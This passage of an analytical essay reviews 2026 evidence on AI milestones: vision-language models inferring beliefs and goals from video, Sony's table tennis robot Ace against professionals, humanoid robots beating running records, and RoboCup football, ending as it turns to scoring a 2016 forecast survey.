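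Some ablations strongly support the objection. *MOTOR-Bench* (2026) is about what students in classroom videos are doing, thinking and feeling. Removing the video lowered the average score only from 42.8 to 39.5 out of 100, so most of the score came from the transcripts. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), two small models did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. However, the classroom videos were often blurred and noisy, so there may have been little to see, and small models are generally poor at using images.

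Other results show that the images matter. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) describes five tasks in which GPT-5 and a Qwen model received subtitles, video frames or both. Subtitles and frames together produced better results than either alone on every task. GPT-5 received only eight frames, and giving it sixteen improved its results slightly on four tasks and worsened them slightly on the fifth.

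The ablation on whole films supports the same conclusion. Qwen3.6, the best model in that test, scored 0.165 with subtitles alone, 0.099 with silent pictures alone and 0.304 with both. Shaar and colleagues conclude that the questions need visual evidence. They are probably right, but the gap between 0.165 and 0.304 may overstate how much. The model hedged far more with subtitles alone (0.770 on their measure, against 0.118 with both), so part of its low score may reflect caution rather than a lack of information.

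In *MultivationBench*, the effect of removing the pictures depends on how strictly the answers are marked. Gemini 3 Flash's score with credit for partly correct answers fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%, but its share of exactly correct answers fell from 35.7% to 13.6%. The text was enough to get a rough idea of a person's motives, and the pictures helped the model identify which ones applied. The text still contained some visual information because it included captions.

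LLaVA-Next-Video, a small model, evidently used the picture to infer goals in the EgoToM videos, but there is little sign that it did so to predict next actions. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the videos, the model's accuracy on goals fell from 61.5% to 47.0%, while its accuracy on next actions rose slightly, from 24.0% to 25.1%.

Multiple-choice options are another possible shortcut. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right goal in 86.0% of the EgoToM questions. When it had to answer in its own words, 75.5% of its answers were true, but only 20.2% were both true and informative. A vague answer such as "to finish the task" is likely to be true but tells us little. The lower score doesn't prove that the options gave the goals away, because the written answers had to meet a stricter standard.

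A model may also answer questions by remembering the story. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes 532 questions from recordings of the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, whose plot branches with the player's choices. It renames the characters and places because there are many guides to the game online. The game's own record usually determines the right answer, even to questions about what would have happened if a character had acted differently. Eight models did reasonably well at recognising intentions but struggled with these alternative outcomes. They often picked an option that matched something conspicuous in the picture.

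To answer the objection, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of different parts of LLaVA-Next-Video while it processed GridToM stories. For many parts, the classifier could predict whether a stated belief fitted what the character had been able to see. Adjusting those parts also improved the model's answers, which suggests that the model makes some use of this information. But the model had received written descriptions along with the videos, so it may have got the information from the text.

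Whether subtitles count as a shortcut depends on the milestone. People listen to the dialogue when they watch a film, so a machine may use the subtitles. For a silent clip like the one of Mark, a written account of his actions removes the need to interpret the video. By that standard, machines have matched people at picking out the goal of a person wearing a camera, but not yet at inferring beliefs.

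### Acting on what somebody else can see

In nearly all these tests, the machine watches without taking part. Chung and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, and *CoMMET* (2026) notes that most existing tests involve a single round of questions and answers. A useful household robot would have to infer what someone wants while they are still moving, act on that inference, and notice if it was wrong.

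Zhang and colleagues tested one part of this ability with still pictures. A model sees a small, a medium and a large block on a table. A figure called the director stands on the other side, where a partition hides the large block from him. When he asks for the largest block to be moved, he must mean the medium one, which is the largest he can see.

When asked which blocks the director saw, the nine models answered correctly 71.3% of the time, but they chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time. Seven of the models failed in all twelve scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in all twelve. The others had understood the instruction, since the six that Zhang and colleagues retested without the partition almost always chose correctly.

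Adults make this mistake too. In a similar experiment in which people reached for objects, adults went for the hidden one 24% of the time and young children 52% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the models. Many models improved when they first had to state what the director could see, and the average score rose to 59.3%. So some models had the necessary information but didn't use it unless prompted. Their makers have since released newer models, which may no longer need the prompt.

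*CARD* (2026) finds a similar gap with a character who holds a lever to keep a gate open for a traveller. If the gate is close enough, the character can see when the traveller is through and let go. If it is too far away to see, letting go might trap the traveller. Four models correctly based their answers on what the character could see when asked what the character knew, but on what had really happened when asked what the character believed. A child makes the same mistake by saying that Sally will look in the box.

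These scenes are all simplified, and none includes a live person who might change their mind or react to the machine. The evidence therefore covers only a few of the skills needed for interaction, and the models' results on those are uneven. Sport requires one of these skills at high speed. A table tennis player, for example, has to anticipate an opponent's shot from the way they move.

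## Can a robot beat a skilled human opponent?

Sony AI's table tennis robot Ace doesn't anticipate shots from its opponent's movements. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, describe a control program that receives the ball's recent positions and spin and the state of the robot's own joints, but nothing about the opponent's body or racket. The program starts work on a shot only once the ball is on its way. A person can seldom wait that long, because the time between shots in a high-level match is often less than half a second, but Ace can because it reacts much faster.

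### One shot in milliseconds

Ace tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court that photograph it 200 times a second. A chip in each camera picks out the pixels that show the ball, and a central computer combines the views to calculate the ball's position. The calculated position is off by 3 millimetres on average and arrives 10.2 milliseconds late. In that time, a ball hit at 20 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres.

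The robot must also measure the ball's spin, which can reach about 160 turns a second and affects both the flight and the bounce. Ace does this by following the logo on the ball. It uses three gaze units because the logo may be on the far side of the ball from one of them. Each unit has swiveling mirrors that keep the ball in view, a telephoto lens, and a sensor that registers only changes in brightness. A neural network makes a quick estimate from the last 15 milliseconds of changes, and a slower but more accurate estimate replaces it when ready. The average error is about four turns a second.

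These measurements go to the policy, the neural network that chooses the robot's movements. Every 32 milliseconds, it sets a target position and speed for each joint to reach 32 milliseconds later. Another program turns the targets into a smooth path with a command for every millisecond, and plans how the arm would stop afterwards. If the new path would make the arm hit the table or itself, the robot follows the previous stopping plan, which is still safe.

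Many earlier robots predicted the ball's path, chose where to hit it and swung there. Ace's policy has no separate prediction step. It has learned from practice which movements lead to good returns, so any prediction is implicit in the network. The gaze units do explicitly forecast the ball's flight, because their mirrors have to keep up with the ball.

The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that rotate. In Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr says a competitive shot needs at least eight joints: three to position the racket, two to angle it, and three to control the shot's speed and strength.

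The delays add up to roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds: 10 for the cameras, 5 for the calculation, up to 5 for the motors, and up to 32 of waiting for the next decision. In one match, a ball clipped the net and Ace returned it. The researchers simulated the same shot with the ball just missing the net. The arm's movements in the two cases began to differ 49 milliseconds after the real ball touched the net, which fits the estimated delay. People usually take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see.

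### Practice in simulation

Ace's policy learned to return shots entirely by sim-to-real transfer, which means training a robot's controller in simulation and then running it on the physical robot. A simulated arm can practise millions of shots without wearing out. But as Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, points out, many systems that do well in simulation fail when they meet real noise and uncertainty. The simulation therefore has to get the physics of the ball nearly right. While the ball is in the air, it uses this equation:

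m dv/dt = −½ c_d ρ π r² |v| v + (4/3) c_M ρ π r³ (ω × v) + m g

The ball has mass m, radius r, velocity v and spin ω. The density of the air is ρ, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and c_d and c_M are coefficients. The first term is drag, the second is the Magnus force, which bends the path of a spinning ball, and the third is the ball's weight. With the researchers' values, the drag on a ball at 20 metres per second is about six times its weight. If a ball at 16 metres per second has a topspin of 95 turns a second, the Magnus force pushes it down with about one and a half times its weight, so a robot that ignored spin would put its racket in the wrong place.

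The researchers modeled the contact between ball and racket with a formula and a small neural network that corrects the formula's errors. They trained the network on recorded games.

By design, the simulation also delays sensor readings by random amounts, adds noise, drops some readings and slightly disturbs the ball after it bounces. A policy that copes with all this is less likely to depend on details that a real table won't reproduce.

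During training, a second network called the critic estimates how good the policy's actions are. The critic receives the ball's true position and spin, which only a simulator can supply, while the policy receives noisy readings like those it will get in a match. The critic can therefore give accurate feedback without making the policy depend on perfect information.

Walia writes that Ace also practised against itself, but Dürr and colleagues describe training only on single shots. Each exercise starts with a ball flying towards the robot, much as a human might have hit it, and ends when the robot hits or misses. The reward depends on whether the robot hits the ball and whether the ball lands on the other side of the table. Some policies also earn a reward for landing the ball in a particular place or giving it a particular spin.

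Ace couldn't simply train on the score, although table tennis has a clear one. Winning a point depends on what the opponent does, and the researchers had no good model of human behaviour to put in the simulator, so they rewarded good returns instead. Table tennis differs from Go in this respect. The lack of a simulated person also makes it hard to practise reading intentions.

Serves work differently because the server controls the ball from the start. A search program generates serves in simulation, and a coach tests them on the real robot. Ace uses only those that are difficult to return and fail no more than 5% of the time over at least 20 attempts.

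### Earlier robots and other sports

Engineers have built table tennis robots since 1983, but usually for an easier version of the game. Some robots received balls from a launcher, covered only part of the table or ignored spin. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot played 29 people under simplified rules and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and lost to all the advanced players.

Racing drones beat champion pilots earlier. In June 2022 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, and its developers published the results in 2023. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. However, a race is much less interactive than a rally, because the course stays the same whatever the other pilot does.

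ETH Zurich's 2025 badminton robot has four legs, an arm and an onboard camera, so it has to track the shuttlecock while moving. It sustained rallies of up to ten shots with people, which suggests that a robot can play a racket sport without cameras around the court. However, the robot is far from winning a match against a trained player.

### The first trial, in April 2025

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. Dürr and colleagues counted players as professional if they competed in an officially recognised professional league. Ando and Sone played in Japan's T.League.

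| Opponents | Format | Matches won by Ace | Games won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | Best of three games | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Two professionals | Best of five games | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |

Ace won seven of its 13 games against the elite players, about what we would expect between equally good players, so the results put it level with them rather than clearly above them. It was weaker than the professionals, but two matches are too few to show by how much.

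The matches used the international federation's rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, even if the score was 11–10. Normally a player has to lead by two. The T.League makes the same exception. The players could choose their own rackets.

Ace won points mainly by returning the ball consistently. The human players' winning shots were faster and had more spin than their average return, while Ace's winning shots were much like its other returns. Its fastest shot reached 16.4 metres per second, and the fastest shot it returned was travelling at 19.6. It returned more than three quarters of balls spinning at up to about 70 turns a second. Ace scored 16 points directly from serves against the elite players, who scored eight, and four against the professionals, who scored seven.

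### Professional opponents in 2026

Ace first beat a professional in December 2025. According to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*, Ace played two elite players and two professionals that month and lost only to one of the professionals.

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers 24 further best-of-three matches played between February and April 2026. Ace won 17 of them and beat seven of its eight opponents at least once. All eight play in Japanese leagues and have had a world ranking, though three had none in April 2026. The table separates the matches with external umpires from Sony's internal ones. It lists each player's highest ranking, and some of these rankings date from 2017 or 2018.

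| Player | Highest world ranking | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | No | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | No | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Okano | 179 (men) | No | 2 of 2 (100%) |
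| Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0 of 3 (0%) |

This account comes from the robot's maker and, unlike the results from April 2025, has not been peer reviewed. It is also slightly inconsistent. According to the text, licensed umpires officiated at every match, but according to a note under the results, the internal matches had no external umpires. Ace won 7 of the 10 matches with external umpires and 10 of the 14 without, about 70% in both cases, so the umpires seem to have made little difference.

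The short format is a bigger reason for caution. A best-of-three match gives the weaker player a better chance than a best-of-five match, so these wins are somewhat easier to get than a win over Ando or Sone would have been. Allowing a game to end at 11–10 also adds luck, though this sometimes hurt Ace, which lost the deciding game to Igarashi 11–10.

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against the four women and 4 of 10 against the four men. Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the women's team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She expected men with a better serve or more power to break through its defence.

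Her estimate for women is plausible. Hirano and Kihara were ranked 31st and 26th in April 2026, and Ace won all five matches against them, although it hasn't played anyone currently in the top ten. Her estimate for men looks too generous. None of Ace's four male opponents has ever ranked higher than 99th, and a player who deserved a ranking of 50th should win more than four matches in ten against them.

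### What changed in a year

Sony AI says it improved Ace mainly by retraining it. The first version switched between several policies to vary its shots. The new one has a single, larger policy that can aim left, right or down the middle, each with topspin, backspin or little spin. The researchers also rewarded it for moving early towards where it would hit the ball. They made the robot's base more than 4 kilograms lighter, fitted stronger motors and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

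The new training data included shots from the matches reported in *Nature* and from later sessions with professionals. Sony AI notes that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to collect data on how they play. AlphaGo Zero could train by playing against itself, but Ace's progress depends partly on finding people willing to play it.

Ace can now hit the ball about as fast as these professionals, but it can't produce their most extreme spin. The 2026 professionals hit at similar speeds to the April 2025 human players but with much more spin. Sony AI therefore suspects that more spin would help Ace improve further.

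### Are the matches fair?

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis in 1983, thinks a person with two eyes has little chance against so many cameras. In the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*, an Associated Press report, he says he doesn't want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony went at the task "mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". Semafor's *Robot beats elite human players at table tennis* similarly notes that the robot has no legs, so it doesn't need to balance. The Standard's *AI table tennis robot can beat elite players Sony says* calls it a bulky industrial robot as big as the table.

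Sony built Ace for this sport, rather than using a standard factory arm fixed in one place. Its sliding joints help it cover an area of 3.6 by 3.6 metres, chosen to match the area from which professionals play most of their shots. The designers also based its top speed on a professional's drive. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press it would be very easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and shot it back too fast for anyone to return. He wanted the robot to have roughly human speed and reach, so that it "has to win by actually playing the game".

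The April 2025 results support Spranger on power, since Ace's fastest shot was slower than the fastest ones it returned. His answer is weaker on the senses, because Sony limited the arm to roughly human speed without similarly limiting how fast the robot sees and reacts. Sony AI (2026) advertised that the system can "perceive, decide, and act faster than humans". Ace's consistency probably depends a good deal on this advantage, because a player who knows the spin precisely and can correct the swing late will make fewer mistakes.

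A test with only two cameras, both mounted on the robot, would show how much the extra views matter. Sony hasn't published one, and it would be hard even for humanoid robots. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that humanoids playing table tennis in Beijing in August depended on ten cameras around the table.

The serve is a smaller exception. Players normally have to toss the ball from their free hand, but Ace has only one arm, so it tosses it from a cup beside the racket. Dürr and colleagues justify this by citing the rule that lets players serve with one hand if a disability prevents the usual toss. That seems reasonable, as nothing suggests the cup gives Ace an advantage.

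Its opponents' unfamiliarity with it may have helped Ace more. Those it played in April 2025 practised with it for two minutes before the match. Dürr and colleagues say that all seven were facing it for the first time, but one may have played it before. Sony AI's project web page, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, names five elite players who took part that month and says that one of them, Mizuki Akagawa, had faced Ace before.

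In the scores from 2026, Ace won 6 of the 8 first meetings (75%) and 11 of the 16 later matches (69%), assuming that Sony AI lists each player's matches in the order they took place. With so few matches, that difference is far too small to show whether people do better once they know the robot. Ryuzaki did seem to adapt, losing his first match 11–3, 11–2 and winning the next two, but Shiomi came back after nearly three weeks and lost both her matches, although Sony may have improved Ace in the meantime. None of the eight players had months to study Ace, as professionals can with a human rival.

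Players also found Ace hard to read. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it in December 2025, told Sony AI that its lack of reactions made it impossible to sense which shots it disliked. Hirano said that she would press harder against a person who seemed discouraged, but that Ace "resets" after a mistake. This advantage is real but hardly unfair, since a human player with a perfect poker face would have it too. Ace also lacks the corresponding advantage, because its policy doesn't take into account the opponent's mood or even position. Dürr and colleagues suggest that modelling the opponent could improve Ace.

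### Since June 2026

The Manifold question about an Olympic champion is still open, because Hirano's medals are silver and Sony doesn't appear to have announced any further matches for Ace since its June account.

In tennis, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Galbot played singles against the former champion Zheng Jie in Beijing on 22 August 2026. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that it exchanged forehands and backhands with her and coped surprisingly well with slices and spin. When she hit a high, looping ball and made the robot run from side to side, it lost its balance and fell on its back, then got up within seconds.

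## Can robots outrun people and play football?

In 2026 two-legged robots beat the men's world records for running at several distances, from 100 metres to the half marathon, but they still play football far worse than people do. A footballer has to deal with team-mates, opponents and a ball they are all trying to reach, whereas a runner can ignore everyone else on the course.

### The Beijing half marathon

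Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 robots finished, and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), most of the robots could hardly move independently, so operators guided them throughout.

At the second race, on 19 April 2026, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before, according to *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW based on agency copy. Honor's robots also took second and third place, in about 51 and 53 minutes, so the winning time was not a fluke.

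News reports disagree about which robot won. Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) calls the winner Lightning, while Jones calls it Shandian and gives the name Lightning to a different robot. China Today calls the winner Flash. Translation probably caused the confusion, since *shandian* is Chinese for "lightning" and Honor entered several robots of the same model. The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) avoids the names and gives the clearest account. One Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but a person was steering it by remote control. The title went to the one that finished in 50:26 because it had navigated by itself, which the scoring rules took into account.

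About 40% of the robots navigated the course autonomously, according to the development zone that hosted the race, and people steered the others. "Autonomous" had a fairly narrow meaning here, since the robots ran on their own side of a barrier and, as Rodney Brooks pointed out, the route was "all pre-mapped". SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon* also quotes him asking how many support people and vehicles had followed the robots. These are good reasons to doubt that the winner could find its way through a crowded street, but they matter less to the comparison with Kiplimo, because elite runners also know the route beforehand and have people to hand them drinks.

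The 2016 survey of AI researchers included a question about a 5-kilometre race. The robots did not race that distance separately, but we can estimate a time from the half marathon. The winner ran 21.0975 kilometres in 50:26, an average of 143.4 seconds per kilometre, which gives 11:57 for 5 kilometres. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a road record of 12:49 in 2021, 52 seconds slower than the robot's estimated time. The 12:35 that Joshua Cheptegei ran on the track in 2020 was also slower.

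This estimate is probably too cautious, since a robot running only 5 kilometres can use its battery faster and has less time to overheat. But the estimate assumes that the robot could match its average pace on another street course, which its engineers would presumably have to map first.

### Longer legs and cooler motors

Honor's engineers dealt with two limits on a running robot, the length of its stride and the heat in its joints. In PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record*, the engineer Du Xiaodi says the team modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes and gave it legs about 95 centimetres long. The whole robot was only 1.65 metres tall. Longer legs let a robot keep the same speed with fewer steps, so its motors swing the legs less often.

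Motors also turn some of their electricity into heat, which over 50 minutes can weaken them or force them to shut down. *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (instrumentation.co.za, 2026) describes a liquid cooling system, adapted from smartphones, that kept the most important parts near 60°C. Changing a battery took about ten seconds and no longer required a restart.

Honor lengthened the legs again for the sprints that summer, to 1.05 metres according to Popa (2026) in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. If the legs swing through the same angle as before, each step is about a tenth longer.

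### Sprints at the World Humanoid Robot Games

At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, from 22 to 26 August 2026, robots from 666 teams competed in 51 events. There were 2,056 robots in all. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. The table combines human records from Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) with rob
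times from Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026), and adds the half marathon.

| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record | Robot's time below the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 10% |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11% |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 31% |
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 12% |

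All five robots in the 100-metre final ran faster than Usain Bolt's record. The robots' lead over people is much larger at 1,500 metres because people tire. The human record average is 9.3 metres per second over 400 metres and 7.3 over 1,500. Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.5 metres per second over 400 metres and 10.6 over 1,500, probably because the standing start made up a smaller part of the longer race.

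Heat and battery life limit a robot over long distances, although it does not tire like a person. The half marathon winner averaged only 7 metres per second. It was a different machine, racing four months earlier on roads with slopes and narrow sections, so we can't say how much of the gap in speed was due to the distance.

The Games also had a standing high jump, in which a robot cleared 2.88 metres, up from a best of 0.95 metres in 2025. Several news outlets compared the new height with Javier Sotomayor's world record of 2.45 metres. If anything, the comparison is unfair to the robot, because Sotomayor had a run-up, which lets an athlete turn forward speed into height. *Autonomous athletes* gives the height of the robot's jump as 3.4 metres, but 2.88 is better supported, and Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports it as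 2.8843.

Most of the improvement in the sprints seems to have come from building robots almost solely for running. *Autonomous athletes* lists stronger joints, a lighter frame and a streamlined body among the changes to Tiangong Ultra. Its developers also replaced software that followed the lines on the track with software that located the robot on a map, which let it run at full speed.

Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the builders had removed many joints from the arms, hips and ankles. The winners had no wrists or hands. The builders also moved weight from the ends of the limbs towards the body. This makes the limbs much easier to swing, because a part's resistance to being swung grows with the square of its distance from the joint. A kilogram 90 centimetres below the hip is nine times as hard to swing as one 30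 centimetres below it.

### Why was sprinting the easy part?

Randolph reports in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that most of the robots in the opening day's sprints ended their runs by crashing into a padded wall. One of them caught fire. A robot in the weightlifting competition crashed into the judges' table.

A robot can practise running more easily than stopping, because running repeats almost the same movement at every step. To stop, it has to change that movement completely within a few steps, without falling. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026) reports that researchers had stopped sprinting robots safely in simulation but not on a real track. To stop from the 100-metre winner's average speed, a robot must lose as much energy as it would gain by falling nearly seven metres.

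Walter called the sprinters "barely humanoid" and said they could only accelerate in a straight line, and could not stop without crashing or follow the bend to slow down. This is a fair description of the robots in the 100 metres, where the winners were too damaged afterwards to stand on the podium, but he can hardly have meant those in the longer races, which presumably had to run round the bends of an oval track. The sprinters also had no hands, so they could not have passed the baton in a relay.

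Popa reports that roboticists consider moving fast along a known course far easier for a robot than folding laundry. A race has a clear score, and the robot doesn't have to pick anything up. When it folds laundry, every shirt lies differently, and the cloth changes shape as soon as the robot touches it.

VICE's *Watching Robots Run a Half-Marathon Is Kind of Hilarious* goes further and compares the half marathon winner to a blender, which nobody admires for making smoother drinks than a person could by hand. It argues that machines outperform us at whatever we build them to do, so a fast running machine should surprise nobody. But engineers also built the 2025 robots to run, and the best of them took almost three times as long as the human record. Running quickly on two legs was a hard problem until very recently, even if it was easier than the problems that remain.

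Brooks's warning against mistaking performance on one task for general competence is more convincing. Someone who runs 100 metres in under ten seconds can also stop, climb stairs and carry a bag, because all of these use the same legs and sense of balance. The sprinting robots show no such connection between skills, and their builders gave up some skills to gain speed.

### What a football match demands

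A robot footballer has to find the ball with its own cameras, work out its own position on the pitch, and decide whether to go for the ball or leave it to a team-mate. To kick, it must balance on one leg, perhaps while an opponent is leaning on it, and if it falls it must get up again. The sprinting robots would play very badly because their main weakness is stopping and turning, which footballers do all the time.

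The robots at RoboCup do all this without an operator. Saklani, in *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds*, notes that people only relay the referee's commands. A team from the University of Texas programmed its robots' teamwork before the matches, but UT Austin (2026) says the robots used reinforcement learning to perceive the ball, move around the field and adapt to their opponents during play.

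Teams of robots can in principle practise against copies of themselves in a simulator, as AlphaGo Zero did. This works as long as their real opponents are also robots. People move differently, and they would look for weaknesses that a copy of the same robot never exploits. A robot team preparing to play the World Cup winners would therefore have the same problem as Ace's developers, who had no good model of a human opponent.

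### How RoboCup gets closer to the human game

RoboCup's Humanoid League changes its rules every year, following a plan for reaching its 2050 goal of beating the human world champions. The pitch, for example, was still small and would have to grow substantially to reach full size, according to *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023). Teams have also had to grow, and the 2018 tournament introduced games with two robots on each side in the class for adult-sized robots, according to *NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2018 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2019).

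In 2026 RoboCup merged the Humanoid League with the Standard Platform League, in which all teams had used the same model of robot, to form the Humanoid Soccer League. Its matches used the same balls as that summer's World Cup, according to B-Human's *RoboCup 2026* (2026). The division for the largest robots grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

Many teams could enter because they no longer had to build a robot. They used the Booster T1, a humanoid from the Beijing company Booster Robotics, and worked on the software. Yang (2026) reports in *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title* that 38 teams used Booster robots and that Chinese-built robots won every gold medal in the two-legged divisions. Not all the winning teams were Chinese. Robohub's *#RoboCup2026* (2026) lists B-Human, a German team from Bremen, as the winner of the middle division.

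Using a shared robot also makes the results easier to interpret. When every team builds its own robot, a team may win because its robot has better motors. If two teams use the same robot, a difference in the score has to come from the software or from luck.

### The matches of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Beijing hosted a three-a-side match between humanoids as a preview of the first Robot Games. The robots struggled to kick the ball and collided in slow motion, according to The Independent's *Collisions and collapses*. They were designed to get up after a fall, but staff had to carry several off on stretchers. At another three-a-side match in Beijing a year later, the robots found the ball, dribbled and shot by themselves, though CGTN's *Humanoid robot football match showcases advances in embodied AI* (2026) mentions occasional falls and mistakes.

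The strongest team in the division for large robots was Hephaestus, from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It won the RoboCup title in 2025 and kept it in July 2026, beating China Agricultural University 6–2 in the final. *清华团队卫冕机器人世界杯人形机器人足球大型组冠军* (陈, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper report, gives its earlier knockout results as 9–1, 8–0 and 5–0, for a total of 28 goals scored and three conceded in four knockout matches.

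The team has been working on this since 2004. Its founder, Zhao Mingguo, recalls in People's Daily's *Chinese team turns humanoid robots into 'football stars'* (2026) that its robots were then far from being able to run, and that keeping one upright was an achievement. Its robots now learn to kick by reinforcement learning, aided by recorded human movements. The team won the five-a-side tournament at the 2025 Robot Games, where all teams had identical robots.

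Hephaestus won 9–1 and 8–0, so it was far ahead of the other robots, but these scores don't measure how well it plays by human standards. A school team could win by the same scores in a very weak league.

On 5 July 2026, the last day of RoboCup, two full teams of eleven humanoids played each other for the first time. B-Human beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The two teams had finished first and second in the middle division, which suggests that their robots were smaller than adult players. In a game this size, each robot has to keep track of many more team-mates, and its position off the ball matters much more. RoboCup's president, Ubbo Visser, told Smith (2026), in *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, that the new hardware and AI had put the sport "on another level".

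### Could they play against people?

People and humanoids played each other at RoboCup 2025. Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* has photographs of the match, but they don't show how hard the people were trying. No humanoid team appears to have beaten even a decent amateur side in a serious match. In Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (2026), experts say that robots are improving much faster than before but still lag far behind human players overall.

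Safety may delay such matches even after the robots are good enough. Cheng Hao, the founder of Booster Robotics, told the Taipei Times (2025) that robots might play football with people in future, but would first have to be completely safe. He imagined matches in which winning didn't matter. A match against the World Cup winners would be competitive, and football allows tackles and shoulder charges, so the robots would have to be fast and strong enough to compete for the ball without seriously injuring anyone.

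This makes the sprinters' speed less useful than it looks. A robot that runs at 11 metres per second would outpace any defender, but a referee wouldn't let it play if it couldn't stop or turn. A designer could make it lighter or pad it, though this would make it somewhat weaker. It is unclear how fast a robot could be and still be safe to play against, and designers whose robots only play other robots have little reason to find out.

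### Table tennis on two legs

Humanoids also played table tennis, a new event at the 2026 Robot Games. All twelve teams used the same full-size robot, and nobody was allowed to steer it. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final. An organiser told Global Times (2026) that a robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a shot and swing.

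The robots had no vision of their own and relied on motion capture, a system of fixed cameras that calculates the 3D positions of objects. Global Times describes eight cameras above the table and two near the net. Sony's robot Ace has about as much outside help, but it slides from side to side on a solid base, while a humanoid has to step towards the ball and keep its balance as it swings.

The Hong Kong team first designed its system for cameras on the robot, then connected it to motion capture for the competition. The external cameras locate the ball more precisely and measure its spin. A humanoid that relied on its own cameras would have a much harder task, because they would move with every step and swing.

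A robot shaped like a person can learn more easily from recordings of people. The Hong Kong team trained its robot partly on recordings of human players, and its leader, Ping Luo, said these were easier to transfer because the robot was nearly as tall as an adult. This weakens one reason for expecting sport to be a late milestone, which is that a robot's arm is too different from a player's for recordings to be much use.

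Shots that landed just over the net were the hardest to return. A person leans over the table to reach them, but a robot that leans too far may hit the table or fall. A human opponent would soon notice this and keep playing short balls.

At the opening ceremony, a humanoid from AgiBot exchanged fast shots with Ding Ning, a former Olympic champion. It was an exhibition without a score, and in an exhibition both sides try to keep the rally going, so we can't tell how good humanoids are at table tennis by human standards. They are surely far behind Ace, which wins competitive matches against professionals.

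### Ten events for one robot

By late 2026 robots could outrun the best people on a prepared course, and could very probably outjump them from a standing start. They were far behind at football and worse than a child at stopping after a sprint.

Their hands were also far behind. Walter calls handling objects the greatest challenge for humanoids, because nobody has yet built a hand that is both skilful and robust. The Robot Games had a separate competition for hands, with tasks that most adults can do without practice, such as opening bottle caps and picking up beans with tweezers.

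Walter thinks a robot might try to beat the human decathlon record in 2027. This would be a better test than any single race if the same robot had to compete in all ten events. Robots have won the 100 metres by going without hands, which they would need for the javelin and the pole vault.

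## How accurate were the dates and the order?

In 2016, machine learning researchers gave a two-legged robot an even chance of beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres by early 2028. By April 2026 a robot could probably have done it, so their date looks about two years too late. They also forecast many other tasks, and we can score all the forecasts together.

### The Brier score

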